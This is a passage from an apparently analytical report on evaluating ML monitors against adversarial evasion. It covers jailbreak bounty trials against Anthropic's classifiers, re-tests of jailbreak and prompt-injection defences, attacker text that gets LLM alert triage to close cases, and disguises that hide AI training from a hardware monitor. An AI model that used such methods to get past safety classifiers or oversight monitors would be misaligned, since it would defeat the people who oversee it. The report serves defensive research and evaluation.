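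|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One monitor for prompt and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% |

Participants estimated that they took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four methods that got the first system to answer all eight questions. In the 2025 trial, nobody had found such a method for the same general design, but that version refused 44% of ordinary traffic. The monitors and questions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the refusal rate. It does show that the earlier result did not carry over to a usable version.

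The ranking of the four systems is uncertain because attackers found so few vulnerabilities. If the production system were no better than the two-stage system, and every query had the same small, independent chance of revealing a vulnerability, attackers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but they would find one or none 48% of the time. Even if the production system were only as good as the first system, they would find one or none about 12% of the time.

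The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. Anthropic estimates that participants spent 1,736 hours on the production system, or 114 queries an hour, so some of the work was probably automated. An attacker who sends many poor queries lowers the vulnerability rate without making the system safer. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two systems. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, which may have affected how many high-risk vulnerabilities participants reported.

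The zero for the two-stage system applies only to the bounty trial. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't give the number of participants in any of the trials, so it is hard to tell how thorough the search by skilled people was.

The refusal rates also need a consistent baseline. The abstract emphasises the production system's low refusal rate, and the paper compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In the newer measurements, however, the earlier design refused 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the production system. The production system's main gain was in efficiency, as it used about one-fortieth of the compute of the second system. The refusal rates cover all ordinary traffic, including any real attacks, so the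 rate of benign refusals may be slightly lower.

An evasion can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the methods that had worked on the earlier design to a test of difficult science questions. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. This loss is similar in role to distortion in images, since an attack that passes the monitor may no longer produce what the attacker wants. The difference between the two methods suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

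All these figures come from the company that built the monitors. The participants did not have the monitors' parameters, so the trials provide little evidence about an attacker who has stolen a copy of the system.

### Faults outside the classifiers

One report in the 2025 trial seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because a software error let the system send the user up to 128 more tokens after the answer monitor had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues attribute this report to the deployment, not to the classifiers, though the distinction makes no difference to the user.

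Leong found another such fault in monitors built from reasoning models, which generate hidden working before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens, three of these models used them all on hidden working and returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. With 500 tokens, two returned valid scores for all 100 prompts and the third for 99. Leong's software recorded an empty reply as 1, the highest risk score, so the monitors appeared to flag everything. Software that recorded it as 0 would let every attack through without any effort from the attacker.

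### Twelve defences tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get content that the model's developer prohibits. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email. Some of the defences are not monitors; three, for example, only change the wording or arrangement of the text given to the model.

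The designers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences. They argue that the original evaluations relied on old collections of attack prompts or on general-purpose searches with little computing power. Like the unaware attacks on image monitors, these attacks were not designed for the defence being tested.

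For the new tests, Nasr and colleagues considered three levels of attacker access: full parameters, output scores, and only the generated text. They chose an attack they expected to work well against each defence and did not limit the attacker's computing power. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited the scoring.

Tests of two defences against prompt injection show how much the choice of attack matters. One defence marks the text that the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

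Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against the first of these defences and 178 against the second. These counts are not success rates. Overall, the participants succeeded in every scenario they were given, whereas the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

The contest matters because automated attacks on text are less reliable than those on images. One widely used gradient search needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues report that expert humans routinely do better than existing automated methods. This is another reason to treat the prompts that stayed blocked in Leong's joint attack as only weak evidence that the defence works.

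Automated searches are still useful because an evaluator can repeat them on many prompts under the same conditions and calculate a success rate. People are better at thinking of attacks that the search was not designed to try. They may also attack parts of the system that the evaluator overlooked, as the participants in Anthropic's first trial did with the scoring method.

The high success rates in the re-test do not contradict Anthropic's results. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all and did not try to measure how much work it took. Anthropic measured how often a limited group succeeded with a given amount of effort. An operator needs both kinds of evidence, since a defence that experts can eventually break may still stop people with less time or skill.

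### The effect of repeated attempts

An attacker's success rate can change with the number of attempts allowed, even when the attacker's initial knowledge is the same. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this on a simulated company network. Detectors raised alerts about suspicious activity, and a language model then decided whether to close each alert or send it to a human analyst. A second language model played the attacker. It wrote some of the text that the first model read, saw only the verdict, and tried again if the alert stayed open.

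The first triage model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, closed 19 of 46 attack cases before the attacker added anything. Of the other 27, the attacker got 6 (22%) closed at the first attempt and 15 (56%) within eight. Including the original 19, the model closed 34 of the 46 cases, or 74%. The 74% is closer to the system's overall failure rate, because the 56% measures only what the added text achieved.

The success rate after eight attempts cannot be calculated from the first-attempt rate alone. If every attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, the attacker would succeed within eight attempts 86% of the time. The actual figure was much lower, probably because some cases were much harder than others. A more capable model, Gemini 4, succeeded on 17% of the remaining cases in one attempt and on no others in three further attempts.

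More attempts and better feedback do not always help an attacker much. In one of Leong's tests, a language model rewrote 30 harmful prompts over 20 rounds and received DeBERTa's score after each round. Only one prompt got past DeBERTa, and a separate language-model monitor caught it. The gradient attack had changed DeBERTa's classification from unsafe to safe for 47 of 100 prompts. DeBERTa's resistance to rewriting is therefore little evidence that it would resist an attacker who has its parameters.

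Canale also tried fixed texts that told the triage model to treat the activity as harmless. Flash-lite closed one case because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none. An evaluation with only these texts would have missed most of the risk, because the texts that worked in the adaptive test were false but plausible explanations of the activity.

A fixed rule let the model close an alert only if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the earlier detectors' risk score was below 0.9. This reduced the attacker's success rate against flash-lite within eight attempts from 56% to 30%. In a separate test without an adaptive attacker, the number of detected attacks that the model erased fell from 17 to 11 out of 39 under the rule, but false alarms reaching analysts rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

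Canale then tested a complete system that linked related alerts and sent the most serious ones directly to analysts. The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks, with four rounds of feedback on each, and failed on all of them. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but another alert about the same attack remained open. Seven cases are too few to show that evasion rarely succeeds, since a method that worked 20% of the time would fail on all seven about one time in five. In three new simulations with no adaptive attacker, the model still erased four attacks.

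## Repeated contests and evidence from deployed systems

Operators retrain their monitors when new attacks appear, and attackers then change their methods. Three studies from 2026 test what happens when at least one side keeps learning. The percentages they report are easy to misread because they depend on which side adapted last.

### Hiding model training from a hardware monitor

Some proposals for regulating AI would require developers to report or stop large training runs, which requires a way to tell what the chips are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a monitor built for this purpose. Once a second, it takes nine readings from a graphics processor (GPU), including power draw, temperature and memory use. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies whether the GPU is training a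 model. The monitor is the only classifier, so an evader succeeds whenever it misses the training. Across all runs, the monitor caught 98.9% of training at a false-positive rate of 3.1%.

Rahman and Tajdari then played both sides of a five-round contest. In each round, they devised disguises that targeted the current monitor's weaknesses, then retrained the monitor on those disguises. In the fifth round, the evader had access to the internals of the fourth-round monitor. One disguise ran a copy of the monitor alongside the job and switched to other work whenever the copy's score rose too high.

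| Round | New disguises | Detected by the previous monitor | Detected after training on them | Detected after training only on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Varying how hard the GPU works | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other programs | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference (running a model without training it) | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
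| 4 | Combined disguises on one GPU | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the work over several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Disguises built with the monitor's internals | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The paper's 94% evasion figure, in the last row, is for the most successful disguise, which the previous monitor detected 6% of the time. The same monitor detected at least one other fifth-round disguise 100% of the time, so 94% is a maximum, not an average.

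The 100% detection rates are for disguises that the monitor had trained on. A random forest with trees of unlimited depth can nearly memorise its training data, and Rahman and Tajdari do not make clear whether they measured these rates on fresh runs. The last column is more informative because it covers disguises that the monitor had not trained on. In the fifth round, 87% is the average for eight variants that trained the whole model, and 43% for three that used LoRA, a method that updates only a few parameters.

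The 43–87% range measures how well the retrained monitor catches attacks designed for an older version, because the fifth-round disguises targeted the fourth-round monitor and nobody rebuilt them for its successor. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that once a monitor has trained on a few such exploits, others become much less effective. However, they did not test an evader with full knowledge of the retrained monitor, and they leave further rounds of that kind to future work.

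Detection of unseen families of disguise averaged 92.2% across all 20 families. That average applies to evaders who pick a family at random, but an evader who knew the results would choose LoRA. The near-perfect detection of disguises on several GPUs matters more for large models, which need many chips, but all of those disguises date from the fourth round, before the evader had access to the monitor's internals.

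Disguises also slow the evader down. For the same amount of data, training takes about three times as much computing as inference, so an evader has to spread the training out or do less of it. One family of disguises involved running up to 20 times as much inference as training. The study does not measure how much useful training each disguise allowed, so its results are incomplete in the same way as those for an image attack reported without the amount of distortion.

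### Which side adapted last

Let Cᵣ be the monitor in round r, Eᵣ the evader who targets it, and Cᵣ₊₁ the monitor retrained on that evader's output. The evader has adapted last when Eᵣ is tested against Cᵣ, and the monitor has adapted last when Eᵣ is tested against Cᵣ₊₁. Detection rates can differ enormously between the two tests, as in the table above, where the first gives 6% and the second 100%. An operator who has just deployed Cᵣ₊₁ gets the higher rate only until somebody builds Eᵣ₊₁.

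*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) always gives the evader the last move. It studies a censor that identifies applications from the sizes, directions and timing of the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection. The evader pads and delays packets to make blocked traffic look like a specific permitted application. The evader trains on a surrogate censor and never queries the real one.

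In each round, Wu and colleagues trained a new evader and tested it on the current censor. They then trained a new censor on the original data plus an equal amount of the latest disguised traffic, correctly labelled. The evader succeeded 82.4% of the time at first and 62.8% after the censor had been retrained once. Further retraining lowered this to 52.4%, 46.8% and finally 43.5%. The final figure is the success rate of a newly trained evader against a censor trained on disguised traffic from only the previous evader, not the share of the original disguises that still worked after four rounds of retraining. A censor also trained on disguised traffic from earlier rounds might have performed better.

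All of these rates come from a setting that Wu and colleagues describe as an upper bound, in which the evader sees all 30 packets before altering the first. When the evader had to commit to each change as the packets arrived, average success against a censor that did not retrain was 33.2% on the same dataset and 5.6% on another. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the contest under this restriction.

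They also tried letting the censor watch 100 packets instead of 30. The evader's success fell from 82.4% to 26.1%, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary traffic. The evader still altered only the first 30 packets, so the result is for an attacker who has not adjusted to the longer window. It therefore can't be compared on equal terms with the result of four rounds of retraining, although it looks better.

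Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage*, reversed the usual roles. Their "attacker" is a classifier that identifies household devices, such as cameras, from encrypted traffic, and the defender is the household, which camouflages that traffic. In this report's terms, the household is the evader. The study has five attacker regimes:

- A0 trains only on ordinary traffic.
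- A1 also trains on traffic with one fixed camouflage.
- A2 trains on traffic from whichever defence it will face.
- A3 is the A2 classifier tested on a new random run of the same adaptive camouflage.
- A4 is a neural network that learns from camouflaged traffic in stages.

Only the classifier retrains, so the regimes are not rounds of a contest. The results are Macro-F1 scores, not evasion rates. Each device gets a score that combines false alarms and misses, and Macro-F1 is the average of these scores. A Macro-F1 of 1 means perfect identification, and a lower value means the camouflage works better.

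| Dataset | No camouflage | Camouflage, A0 | Camouflage, A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2022 | 0.917 | 0.796 | 0.925 |
| IoT Sentinel | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.791 |
| UNSW | 0.854 | 0.732 | 0.832 |

On CIC-IoT-2022, a classifier trained on camouflaged traffic identified devices as well as it would have without camouflage. On UNSW it recovered most of the performance lost to camouflage, and on IoT Sentinel it recovered half. IoT Sentinel is by far the smallest dataset, with 178 camouflaged training samples compared with 4,500 in each of the others, so the camouflage may have kept working there partly because the classifier saw so little of it.

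The A3 scores were almost identical to those for A2. The camouflage included random choices, but making new ones gave no new protection once the classifier had learned their overall pattern. Rahman and Tajdari's unseen disguises were harder to detect because they used different methods. Researchers who claim to test unseen attacks should therefore state whether they held back whole methods or only new examples of familiar ones.

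### What attackers of deployed systems have done

In these contests, researchers chose the attacks. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2023), by Apruzzese and colleagues from academia and industry, examines what attackers choose in practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to build a real attack.

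Part of Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence came from a deployed detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* summarises the result as small traces of inputs altered to avoid detection, none of which used a published adversarial attack. The phishers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words. Apruzzese and colleagues also described Facebook's spam detection, where the model that examines content comes late in a long series of checks for automation, improper access and other malicious activity. A spammer who evaded only the model would still have to pass all the other checks.

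Later papers have mostly repeated this finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders cannot access a deployed detector's gradients, and operators do not design these systems to answer outsiders' queries. The paper considers blind changes the most practical attack because they require neither gradients nor queries. It adds an argument but no new data on attackers, citing Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that anyone has used gradients to hide a real intrusion.

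Individual cases give more detail about how attackers get their information. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes four from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems:

- A misconfigured server exposed source code and credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Anyone who found them could have downloaded information about its models.
- Proofpoint, an email security company, included its spam detector's scores in the headers of scanned emails. Researchers sent many emails, collected the scores, trained a surrogate and used it to design messages that evaded the detector.
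- Researchers at Kaspersky attacked their own company's malware detector. They trained a surrogate on its yes-or-no answers, and attacks built on the surrogate worked.
- In 2018, two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to fool a facial recognition system, and a modified phone fed the images directly into it. Their shell company then issued fake tax invoices.

Security researchers produced the first three cases. Only the last involved criminals, whose method was closer to trial and error than to optimisation. The four cases show that somebody could obtain the necessary information, but not how often criminals do so.

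Surveys of practitioners measure awareness and preparation, not attacks, so they do not fill this gap. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites a 2020 study in which only 6 of 28 companies, across 11 industries, were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. It also cites surveys from 2021 and 2022 to show that most practitioners were unfamiliar with adversarial machine learning. These surveys give a reason to expect few reports, because a company that has never heard of these attacks is unlikely to recognise one.

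### The case for planning around cheap attackers

Raff and colleagues argue that most businesses don't need robust models, mainly because anyone with full knowledge of a system usually has an easier way to do harm. A person who can secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily edit the patient's record. A malware author can use a standard packing tool, which disguises a program's contents, without knowing anything about machine learning.

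*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* makes a similar argument about a published attack on a hospital monitor that looks for improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the monitor's parameters and some or all of the access log. In the partial-knowledge test, the attacker knew 30% of a week's log, or about 24,700 entries. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would know of 140 entries from their own work. Colleagues' work would add some, but hardly enough to reach 24,700. An attacker with help from the hospital's technical staff could bypass the monitor altogether.

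Protection against rare attacks also costs something on every ordinary day. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one of accuracy A − z. A share p of inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on other inputs. The average cost per input is then

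ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

so the robust model is cheaper when

cₐp(A − z) > cₙ(1 − p)z

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z < pA. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This leaves out training the robust model, which Raff and colleagues say can require 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

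The acceptable loss of accuracy depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises from 0.95 to 8.7 points if a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, but falls below 0.1 points if, at that same cost, attacks make up only 0.01% of inputs. A marketplace could use the same reasoning for a stricter monitor, with z as the extra share of honest uploads it rejects. Raff and colleagues chose the attack rates and costs for each type of attacker by their own judgement, and put the rate of full-knowledge attacks at about zero, so the model does not show that robustness is a bad investment in general.

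They make exceptions for companies that have already had data stolen and for models that run on customers' devices. For other companies, they recommend measures outside the model, such as requiring a credit card to open an account or retraining every few months so that old attacks stop working.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* reports a small test of such a system-wide defence. The attacker had to fool a robustly trained image classifier through queries, while a version of Blacklight, the monitor that looks for near-copies, compared each round of queries with the last 50 rounds. An attacker who ignored the monitor succeeded in 13 of 100 trials. Sending unrelated images for 15 rounds between attack rounds raised this to 19, and gaps of more than 35 rounds raised the success rate to almost 100%. The paper argues that such monitors are still useful because the attacker has to guess the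 size of the memory, and a wrong guess raises an alarm and gives the operator time to respond. But the protection in this test depended on the attacker not knowing that size, which an employee could leak or an attacker could find by experiment.

### The case for assuming full knowledge

Any figure that depends on the attacker's ignorance holds only until the attacker learns more. The Clearview and Proofpoint leaks did not involve weaknesses in the models. Sometimes the company includes the information in its product. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers studied a copy of the antivirus program Cylance and found a list of text fragments that marked files as safe. Adding those fragments to malware made the program classify it as harmless. Raff and colleagues accept that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies.

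The hardware monitor is another example. Rahman and Tajdari call their fifth round a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. But they also released their classifier and invited others to attack it, so anyone who deploys the released version faces this scenario by default. A regulator could train a private version, but an evader could use the published code to train a close surrogate.

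Wu and colleagues measured how much less often evasion succeeds when the attacker trains against a surrogate instead of the real model. Their evader succeeded 89% to 94% of the time against the censor it had trained on, and 6 to 14 percentage points less often against a separately trained censor of the same design. This supports the view that secrecy adds little protection, at least when the evader can collect traffic from the same network. When the evader trained on traffic from a different kind of network, its success rate fell to between 42% and 49%. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. Secrecy can therefore help considerably, but how much it helps depends on how closely outsiders can imitate the defender's data, which the defender may not know.

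The absence of gradients in field reports also provides only limited reassurance. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests attacks that use gradients to choose promising changes to a file and then try them. It assumes that a real attacker could run much the same search with randomly chosen changes, which would probably take more attempts but require only the detector's responses. Attackers may also avoid complicated methods because simple ones still work. If blurring an image gets a phishing page past a monitor, attackers have no reason to compute gradients, but they would have one if blurring stopped working.

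The two positions partly address different questions. An operator who wants to know next month's losses from fraud needs the attack rates, costs and habits of the people who are attacking now. A full-knowledge test would greatly overstate those losses if almost nobody has that knowledge. A regulator deciding whether a monitor can enforce a treaty has to consider a few determined opponents with money and years to prepare, so the full-knowledge result is the safer guide.

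Researchers disagree about whether monitors that fail the full-knowledge test are still useful. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that researchers discard such monitors too readily, since a monitor that slows attackers down is useful alongside other defences. The evidence supports this for attackers who must query a live system, but such a monitor does not help against someone who already has an accurate copy of it.

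### Attacks that never enter the records

Both sides cite field evidence, but an operator's records consist mainly of attacks that somebody caught. Suppose 1,000 altered rifle photos reach the marketplace in a month, of which 900 are crude and 100 come from an optimised attack. The marketplace catches 80% of the crude ones and 5% of the optimised ones.

| | Crude | Optimised | Optimised share |
|---|---|---|---|
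| Attempted | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Caught | 720 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Missed | 180 | 95 | 35% |

An analyst who studied the 725 caught photos would conclude that optimised attacks are very rare, although sellers used them for more than a third of the rifles on sale. Caught photos underrepresent the attacks that work best. The analyst might not recognise even the five optimised attacks that the marketplace caught, since faint noise in a photo can also come from a poor camera or compression.

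This does not justify assuming that hidden attacks are common. The records would look much the same if only five optimised photos had arrived and the marketplace had caught them all. Some missed attacks are also discovered later, when a buyer complains or a company traces a loss. The lack of any known case after years of interest is therefore some evidence that gradient attacks are rare, and this evidence is stronger where successful attacks leave visible damage.

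Publication adds further selection, because researchers publicise their successes while companies have reasons not to disclose that their systems failed. The review of real-world attacks by Raff and colleagues also excluded cases that relied only on human effort. That suits a study of automated attacks, but it leaves out the kind of simple manipulation that Apruzzese and colleagues found on phishing pages.

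Organised contests avoid part of the problem because organisers can record every attempt. In Anthropic's bounty trials and the prompt-injection contest described earlier, the organisers could examine attacks that got past the monitors as well as those that failed. But the participants were volunteers working for prizes, so their choices do not show what criminals usually do.

Raff and colleagues recommend random audits, in which reviewers carefully check a random sample of all the system's decisions, including those on inputs that raised no alarm. If the marketplace accepted 100,000 photos that month, including the 275 missed rifles, an audit of 2,000 accepted photos would find five or six of the rifle photos on average, about two of them optimised. If an audit of 3,000 randomly chosen accepted photos finds no attacks, the marketplace can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about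 0.1% of the photos it accepts. To show that they make up less than one in a million, it would have to check about three million photos.

An audit works only if the reviewers can recognise what the monitor missed. A rifle in a photo is easy to recognise, but a training run disguised as inference is much harder, because the reviewers would have to inspect the developer's code. Rahman and Tajdari designed their monitor to make that inspection unnecessary.

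## How published evaluations report detection and evasion

An operator without their own audit results must rely on published evaluations. Surveys of that literature have found that many papers omit facts readers need to make comparisons, such as the full extent of the attacker's knowledge, the perturbation budget or the classifier's error rate before the attack.

### What the surveys found

Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers, all from 2022 or later, and kept 20 for their quality and relevance. None of the 83 used any information about a defence. By their count, only one of the papers they compared tested its attack on defended ImageNet classifiers, and four tested theirs on defended CIFAR-10 classifiers. Only two used an existing evaluation framework.

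Some attacks also relied on knowledge that their papers did not list. For example, most of the transfer attacks used the target's own training procedure to build surrogates. A reader could easily conclude that an outsider could run such an attack, but the attacker needed information that a company might keep private.

Other omissions made the success rates hard to compare. One transfer attack on ImageNet had a budget of 10/256 and another had 8/256, while the paper on a third did not specify a budget. Several papers omitted the classifier's error rate on unaltered images, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum had to use a figure from a different paper.

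The error rate on unaltered images matters because an attack's measured success rate includes mistakes the classifier would have made anyway. The one attack tested on defended ImageNet classifiers had an average success rate of 68.5%, but those classifiers mislabelled 39.3% of unaltered images. On one defended CIFAR-10 classifier, which mislabelled 15.1% of unaltered images, one attack raised the error rate to 47.0% and another only to 21.3%.

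Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose a score that takes this into account. If s is the success rate and b the error rate on unaltered inputs, the score is s² − b². It is negative when the attack does worse than no attack. However, s² − b² equals (s − b)(s + b), so the same increase in errors scores higher when the classifier was already less accurate. An attack that raises errors from 10% to 30% scores 0.08, while one that raises them from 60% to 80% scores 0.28. Reporting s and b separately avoids this problem.

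The survey covers papers on attacks, so its counts do not show how often designers of monitors state what their attackers know. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) looked at security research more broadly in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They identified ten common pitfalls, checked 30 papers from leading security venues for them, and concluded that they were widespread. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists the ten, which include inappropriate threat models and performance measures, neglect of base rates, and testing only in the laboratory.

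A comparison of 11 detectors illustrates the danger of testing only in simulation. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, ran them on a simulated chemical plant and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The attacks altered sensor readings and control commands but were not optimised against the detectors, so the results belong with those for unaware attackers. When the attack added an artificial oscillation to the flow, the best of four classical statistical methods flagged 100% of the altered readings on the simulator but only 6% at the real facility. The two plants also differ in other ways, so Blakely does not attribute the whole drop to simulation.

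*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a taxonomy of attacks and a glossary, intended as a common language for later standards and practice guides. NIST describes the guidance as voluntary. A shared vocabulary would help with labels such as "black-box", but two papers that use a term identically can still test different attacks at different thresholds.

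### Choosing a measure

The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the easiest measure to convert into a workload. Most of Blakely's detectors score one sample every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and 1% means about 29. Blakely set the 0.1% limit before seeing any results, so it could not be chosen to favour a particular detector. The conversion depends on how often a detector produces a score. One of the neural detectors produced about one score for every 20 from the others, so the same percentage gave it far fewer false alarms.

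Measuring a low false-positive rate also requires enough benign test data. With 200 benign images, the measured rate moves in steps of 0.5 percentage points, so it cannot be 0.1%. Plotting software joins the measured points with sloping lines, and a reader may take a detection rate from the line that no threshold can produce. Blakely instead uses the last achievable point within the false-positive limit. One detector gave only about 11 distinct scores across some 11,500 benign samples, so Blakely left it out of the comparisons at low false-positive rates.

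The AUC does not require choosing a threshold, but very different monitors can have the same AUC. Suppose one monitor detects half of all attacks with no false positives but cannot distinguish the rest from benign inputs. Another detects no attacks until its threshold is low enough to flag 25% of benign inputs, and then detects all of them. Both have an AUC of 0.75. At a 1% false-positive rate, the first detects about half of the attacks and the second detects none.

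Like any detection measure, the AUC depends on the attack. The honeypot monitor had an AUC of 0.994 when Bryniarski and colleagues tried a simple one-step attack on the classifier, but their full-knowledge attack reduced it to below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing.

The joint evasion rate is the closest measure of an operator's losses, but unlike robust risk with detection, it covers only the attacks tested.

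Mean distortion, as noted earlier, does not show how many inputs get through at a given budget. Success at each budget does. Let S(ε) be the share of inputs that the attacker can get past both components with a distortion of at most ε. If the attack eventually succeeds on every input, the mean distortion is the area between this curve and 100%:

mean distortion = ∫₀^∞ (1 − S(ε)) dε

Different curves can enclose the same area. Suppose every rifle photo needs a distortion of 3 to get past one monitor, while half need 1 and half need 5 to get past another. The mean is 3 for both. With a budget of 2, the attacker gets no photos past the first monitor and half of them past the second. With a budget of 4, he gets all of them past the first and still only half past the second.

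Erba and colleagues measured the attacker's budget by the number of sensors altered in a water distribution system, rather than by changes to pixels. Altering 4 of 82 sensors reduced the detection rate from 68% to 12%. The detector already missed 32% without concealment, so concealment accounts for 56 percentage points of the 88% it missed afterwards.

### Equal rates with different denominators

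Suppose two papers each test a monitor on 1,000 attempted attacks and report a detection rate of 90%. Paper A counts only attacks that fooled the classifier, while Paper B counts every attempt.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fooled the classifier | 200 | 500 |
| Flagged among those | 180 | 400 |
| Flagged among attacks that failed anyway | Not counted | 500 |
| Reported detection rate | 180/200 = 90% | 900/1,000 = 90% |
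| Joint evasion rate | 20/1,000 = 2% | 100/1,000 = 10% |

The second system lets through five times as many attacks. Its monitor's detection rate counts 500 flagged inputs that the classifier had already labelled correctly. By Paper A's method, the rate would be 80%.

Rates for monitors that watch a process over time are also ambiguous. Blakely's detection rate is the share of altered samples that a detector flags, which can differ greatly from the share of attacks that an operator notices. If a monitor flags all 900 samples of one long attack and misses 100 attacks that last one sample each, it has flagged 90% of the altered samples but detected only one of the 101 attacks. The share of attacks noticed can also be higher than the share of samples flagged, since an operator may need only one alarm to notice a long attack.

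The false-positive rate depends just as much on the choice of benign inputs. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested a monitor that checks predictions of how long an engine will last before it fails. At the same threshold, the monitor sent 2.7% of unaltered cases to a human when all 10,196 test cases were used, but 8% when cases were sampled only from engines that had begun to wear out. An operator with an ageing fleet should expect a rate closer to 8%.

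### Averages and worst cases

A paper that tests several attacks can combine their results in different ways. Suppose three attacks on the same 100 rifle photos get 30, 20 and 10 of them past the marketplace. The average evasion rate is 20%, and the best single attack's rate is 30%. If 50 different photos get through with at least one of the three attacks, the worst-case rate per photo is 50%.

Each figure applies to a different attacker. The average applies to someone who picks a method at random, and the 30% to someone who has learned which method usually works best. The 50% applies to a full-knowledge attacker, who can test every version before uploading one. A query attacker would have to upload the failed versions too, and a stateful monitor could detect them.

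In Blakely's simulator tests, the best classical detector for each attack flagged every altered sample in six of the seven attacks. The seventh was a replay, which substitutes an earlier recording for the live readings, and no classical detector flagged any of it at the 0.1% false-alarm limit. The average detection rate is 86%, but an attacker who chose replay would never set off an alarm. The 86% also assumes that the plant has the best detector for each attack. Running all four detectors to achieve this could raise the false-alarm rate to 0.4%, or about 12 false alarms a day instead of three.

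Averages over classifiers hide similar differences. Fenaux and Kerschbaum cautioned that nobody had run transfer attacks on defended ImageNet models. On CIFAR-10, however, one transfer attack was tested on five defended classifiers, with success rates from 21.6% to 52.2%. They give the average as 47.5%, but their five figures average 42.5%. The corrected average is close to those of two white-box attacks, 42.1% and 41.7%, though those attacks were tested on different classifiers.

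### Base rates

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate. Arp and colleagues cite Axelsson's 2000 paper on this problem in intrusion detection. Suppose the marketplace receives one million uploads, of which 100 are attacks, and the monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag 9,999 of the 999,900 benign uploads.

| | Unaware attackers, 90% detected | Better-informed attackers, 10% detected |
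|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 10 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Missed attacks | 10 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.89%, or 1 in 112 | 0.10%, or 1 in 1,001 |

If reviewers check 500 randomly chosen alarms, they will find on average four or five attacks in the first case and one attack in every two such samples in the second. Total alarms fall only from 10,089 to 10,009, so an operator who watches alarm volume would not notice that attackers had learned to avoid the monitor.

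In general, if a share p of inputs are attacks, d is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

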